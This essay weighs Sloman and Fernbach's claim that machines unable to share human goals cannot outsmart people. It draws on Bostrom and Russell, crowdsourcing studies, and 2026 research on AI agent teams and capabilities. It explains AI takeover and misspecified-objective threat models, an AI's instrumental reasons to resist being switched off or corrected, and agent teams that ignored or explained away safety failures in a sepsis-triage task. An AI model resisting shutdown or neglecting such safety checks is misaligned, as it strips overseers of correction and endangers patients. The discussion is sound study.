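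In a 2025 interview with Faithful Politics, *Why We Think the Way We Do with Cognitive Scientist Steven Sloman*, Sloman explains shared intentionality much as he did in 2017, using the example of a couple working together to build a family. But he is now more cautious about who is capable of it, and says there is a "big argument in the literature" about whether only humans are. He rules out insects, leaves the question open for chimpanzees and mentions that some people think dogs are better at it than chimpanzees. He doesn't apply the idea to AI in this interview, but if shared intentionality isn't unique to humans, machines can't be excluded just for being nonhuman, and the case against them has to rest on what they lack.

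In both interviews, Sloman calls AI impressive at intuition and weaker at deliberation. He illustrates the difference with arithmetic: the answer to 7 + 5 simply comes to mind, but to add 362 and 471, people have to work through steps they are aware of. In SecureTalk's *Why Security Leaders Struggle With Security Culture* (December 2025), he says that language models are great models of intuition but "nowhere near what humans can do" in deliberation, though they may get there. His claim about deliberation was already hard to defend, because AI companies had been selling models that work through long problems in written steps for about a year. Sloman could reply that deliberation requires being aware of the steps as well as taking them, but that would bring back the question of machine consciousness, which the 2017 argument also faced.

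Sloman doesn't say in either interview whether AI could share intentions with people, or whether he expects superintelligence. He comes closest on SecureTalk, where he describes a rejected grant proposal about the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible gets rid of humanity to free up resources. He proposed first teaching the AI "sacred values", absolute rules about right and wrong actions, such as a ban on murder. He thought that once the AI had internalized them, it might weigh consequences better, partly because its values would match the user's.

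The proposal assumes that a machine can take on human values in some useful sense, which is more than Sloman and Fernbach allowed in their 2017 book. But having the same values is not the same as sharing a goal. Two people can both believe that murder is wrong without working on anything together.

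## Does superintelligence require shared intentionality?

Sloman and Fernbach draw a reassuring conclusion from their claim that machines can't share goals with people. In 2017 they used it to answer the worry about superintelligence, meaning an intelligence that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Machines that can't share attention and goals, Sloman and Fernbach write, "will never be able to read our minds and outsmart us". Their argument has four steps:

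1. Machines cannot share attention and goals with people, and nothing suggests that they soon will.
2. A machine that cannot share attention and goals cannot understand people.
3. A machine that cannot understand people cannot outsmart them.
4. So an evil superintelligence, pursuing its own goals at humanity's expense, is not a near worry.

They also say they see no superintelligence of any kind on the horizon, which is a broader claim than the argument supports. A machine could far surpass people in mathematics, chemistry and engineering without understanding anyone. The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that a machine has to be evil, or at least outwit people, to do them great harm.

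The evidence on whether machines can share goals is mixed, but the later steps of Sloman and Fernbach's argument could be wrong even if machines never share a goal with a person.

### Understanding people without sharing their goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence roughly as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general." His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A machine could plan brilliantly even if its only final goal were to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complex goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

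The orthogonality thesis is relevant to the claim that machines can't understand people without sharing their goals, though it isn't about shared intentionality. Predicting what people will do is a prediction task like any other. A machine whose only goal was to count sand could get good at predicting people, and would have a reason to if they were likely to stop it from counting. Poker players likewise predict opponents whose goals are directly opposed to their own.

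Sloman and Fernbach could reply that understanding people is more than predicting them. The friend in the passenger seat, who works out why the driver wants an odd route and adopts that aim, understands the driver in a richer sense. This kind of understanding more plausibly requires shared goals, but it is less plausible that a machine needs it to outsmart people, because prediction may be enough. The argument works only if "understand" means the same thing in both steps.

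Games provide a counterexample to the claim that outsmarting people requires understanding them. In 2017, the year the book came out, the program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world champion at the board game Go. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) describes the search algorithms in such programs as close relatives of those that find routes for GPS devices. So technology closely related to GPS, the book's main example of a machine that doesn't understand its user, could outsmart the best human player. Go has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, so the win is weak evidence about whether a machine could outsmart people in politics or business.

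Bostrom's thesis is also limited to which minds are possible, and doesn't cover which ones anyone will build or when. So it counts against the word "never" in Sloman and Fernbach's claim, but not against their view that superintelligence isn't near.

### Harm from a badly specified goal

Russell's main argument is that a machine doesn't have to be evil to be dangerous. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. But people can't state their objectives completely and correctly. A very capable machine could do enormous damage to something its objective leaves out, and might act in advance to stop anyone from interfering. Russell stresses that the machine doesn't need to become conscious or invent its own goals, because people will have given it the faulty objective. He compares this to the stories in which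 a genie grants three wishes, and the third wish is always to undo the first two.

Bostrom explains that such a machine might resist correction because almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve if the machine continues to exist and keeps that goal. It would therefore have reason to prevent people from switching it off or changing its goal, even if it placed no value on its own survival and had no ill will toward anyone.

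Sloman and Fernbach find it reassuring that machines don't share people's goals, while Russell sees the danger in a powerful machine whose objective differs from people's. The GPS device has a harmless version of this fault when it keeps minimizing travel time even though the driver would rather arrive late.

Russell proposes building machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain about what those are. He and his colleagues model this as an "assistance game", in which the person knows the goal and the machine has to learn it from what the person does. A machine of this kind has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine first gives the user a chance to switch it off, and the user knows whether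 the plan is good, the bad outcome is worth 0 instead of −10 and the expected value rises to 6. In general, if U is the plan's uncertain value to the user,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of letting the user decide, and the right side is the value of the best decision the machine could make on its own. The calculation depends on users acting in their own interest, which they don't always do. Russell points out that a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose.

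In an assistance game, a person and a machine work towards the same objective. The person may try to teach the machine what that objective is, and the machine may interpret the person's actions as teaching. At least in a mathematical model, this comes close to the mutual awareness that Sloman and Fernbach require for sharing goals.

Russell was closer to Sloman and Fernbach on timing. In 2022 he wrote that general-purpose AI was not close and that language systems' understanding was brittle and "often parrot-like". But he saw no fundamental obstacle to general-purpose AI. His examples of what was missing were decision-making over long timescales and learning that builds on earlier knowledge, and he did not include shared goals.

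### A reply from the community of knowledge

Sloman and Fernbach's wider theory suggests a better reply than the argument in their chapter. It is a reconstruction, not something they say there.

If human intelligence lies in communities, being cleverer than any one person isn't enough for a machine to overpower humanity, because it would be up against everyone who runs power stations, repairs cables and makes computer chips. Each of them knows only a small part of what keeps the machine running, and much of that knowledge isn't written down. To use it, the machine would need their help with problems nobody had foreseen, and people give that kind of help most readily to those who share their goals. A machine outside the community would be like the Polar Inuit after the epidemic, who depended on knowledge they could no longer reach.

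This is a good reply to the idea of a lone genius in a box, but it is weaker given Sloman's later distinction between collaboration and outsourcing. A homeowner benefits from a plumber's knowledge by paying for it, and a machine with money could do the same. The sailors on a secret mission help achieve a goal they don't know. The reply also doesn't address Russell's main worry, because people might willingly cooperate with a machine whose objective later turns out to be wrong.

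### People as the real superintelligence

Sloman and Fernbach think technology is producing a kind of superintelligence made of people. Crowdsourcing combines contributions from many people into one answer or product. The navigation app Waze, for instance, builds a map of traffic conditions from the reports of thousands of drivers, each of whom knows about the road they are on. Sloman and Fernbach say the advance comes from connecting people, not from clever reasoning by the machine. They expected future platforms to bring together temporary teams of experts from around the world. Designers would first have to work out how to attract the right experts, divide the work among them, and share the risks and rewards fairly.

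Sloman and Fernbach think that even a large crowd needs some members who know the subject. Their example is Pallokerho-35, or PK-35, a Finnish soccer club that let its fans vote by cell phone on recruiting, training and even tactics. The team did poorly, the club fired its coach and the experiment ended. One club's bad run is weak evidence, since teams lose for many reasons. Their point about Amazon is more informative. Average customer ratings there don't match expert evaluations very well, and they are too high for expensive products and beloved brands.

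Sloman and Fernbach's example of a successful crowd comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where people guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. They say the average guess was within 1%. The statistician Francis Galton studied 787 guesses in *Vox Populi* (1907). He gave the true weight as 1,198 pounds and the middle guess as 1,207, which is 0.8% too high and agrees with their account.

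But Galton's figures contain small errors. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) went back to Galton's working papers and found that the ox weighed 1,197 pounds and the middle guess was 1,208. The mean of all the guesses was 1,197. Only one competitor guessed that weight, so the mean was as accurate as the winning guess and more accurate than all the others.

A simple identity explains how this can happen:

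(error of the mean)² = average squared individual error − variance of the guesses

The standard deviation of the guesses and the typical individual error (the square root of the average squared error) were both about 62 pounds, because the errors above and below the true weight canceled out completely. If everyone had guessed 50 pounds higher, the guesses would have been just as spread out, but the mean would have been 50 pounds too high. Averaging removes scattered errors but not shared ones, which is why adding more customers won't correct Amazon's ratings of beloved brands. So it's not quite right that a crowd needs expertise to guess a number well. Amateurs whose errors cancel out can do better than experts who all make the same mistake.

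The ox competition can't show how much expertise a crowd needs, because the competitors wrote their names and addresses on their cards but not their occupations. Some of them were butchers and farmers. Perry-Coste (1907) titled a letter that same year *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, crediting the result to experts rather than the people. Galton answered that about 800 competitors were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were wild, but admitted he had no facts to test this. He suggested that future competitions ask for people's occupations.

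### Communities of machines

Bostrom also thinks a community could be a superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists three forms: one that thinks like a human but much faster, one that can do intellectual work people can't do in practice, and one made of many smaller intellects. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, he requires the collective form to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Waze falls far short of that because it deals only with traffic. In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, Bostrom warns that a society with greater collective intelligence isn't necessarily wiser or better off.

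More importantly, Bostrom's smaller intellects can be AI agents instead of people. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Few human research projects divide cognitive labor on this scale, and the agents didn't need the incentives that Sloman and Fernbach thought would be hard to design for human experts.

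The result counts against the claim that no kind of superintelligence was on the horizon, at least in mathematics. It doesn't show that machines can understand people, since a proof about fluids doesn't require understanding people. It also doesn't show that the agents worked independently of the human community of knowledge. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

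Machine communities also have their own weaknesses. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders that all ran on the same Anthropic model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient, were incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal, which brings the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445.

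The teams gave up far more safety than the single agents did. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps, and on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest.

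Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents each working on one module were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe. When they did notice a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. On the sepsis task, the only remedy that worked reliably across models was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead authorized to change any file.

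Sloman and Fernbach could take this as support for their claim that machines don't share goals. The agents knew the overall goals, but many acted as if only their own piece mattered. But human groups fail in the same way, and Srinivasan and colleagues cite psychological studies of bystanders and research on the *Challenger* shuttle disaster. So the failure doesn't show that a group's members can't share a goal. The experiment also supports Russell's point that harm doesn't require malice, since every agent was cooperative and ran on a model that its developer had trained to behave safely.

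### How fast AI is advancing, and what limits its effects

The rapid improvement of AI also challenges the prediction that no superintelligence was on the horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. This trend is evidence about how near superintelligence is, but it doesn't show whether machines need shared goals to understand people.

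The results of METR's tests of judgment give more support to Sloman and Fernbach's view. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful evaluation depends partly on understanding what the researchers want to find out, so the first failure may reflect a weakness in understanding people. It may also just reflect how developers train models, since reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can check.

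Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the speed of technical progress will. For example, AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

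This argument shares an important claim with Sloman and Fernbach's, that much of the power to get things done lies in human communities and institutions, so a cleverer machine doesn't transform society by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, likewise rejects treating AI as something like a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

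But Sloman and Fernbach placed the main limit inside the machine, in its inability to share attention and goals, while Kapoor and colleagues place it mostly outside, in regulations, professions and organizations. Clinical trials would still delay a machine that fully shared its users' goals, and faster trials could let a machine that shared nobody's goals change medicine. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Sloman and Fernbach were "not too worried" about an evil superintelligence, whereas Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defenses against AI's risks, above all a society that can withstand the damage when something goes wrong.
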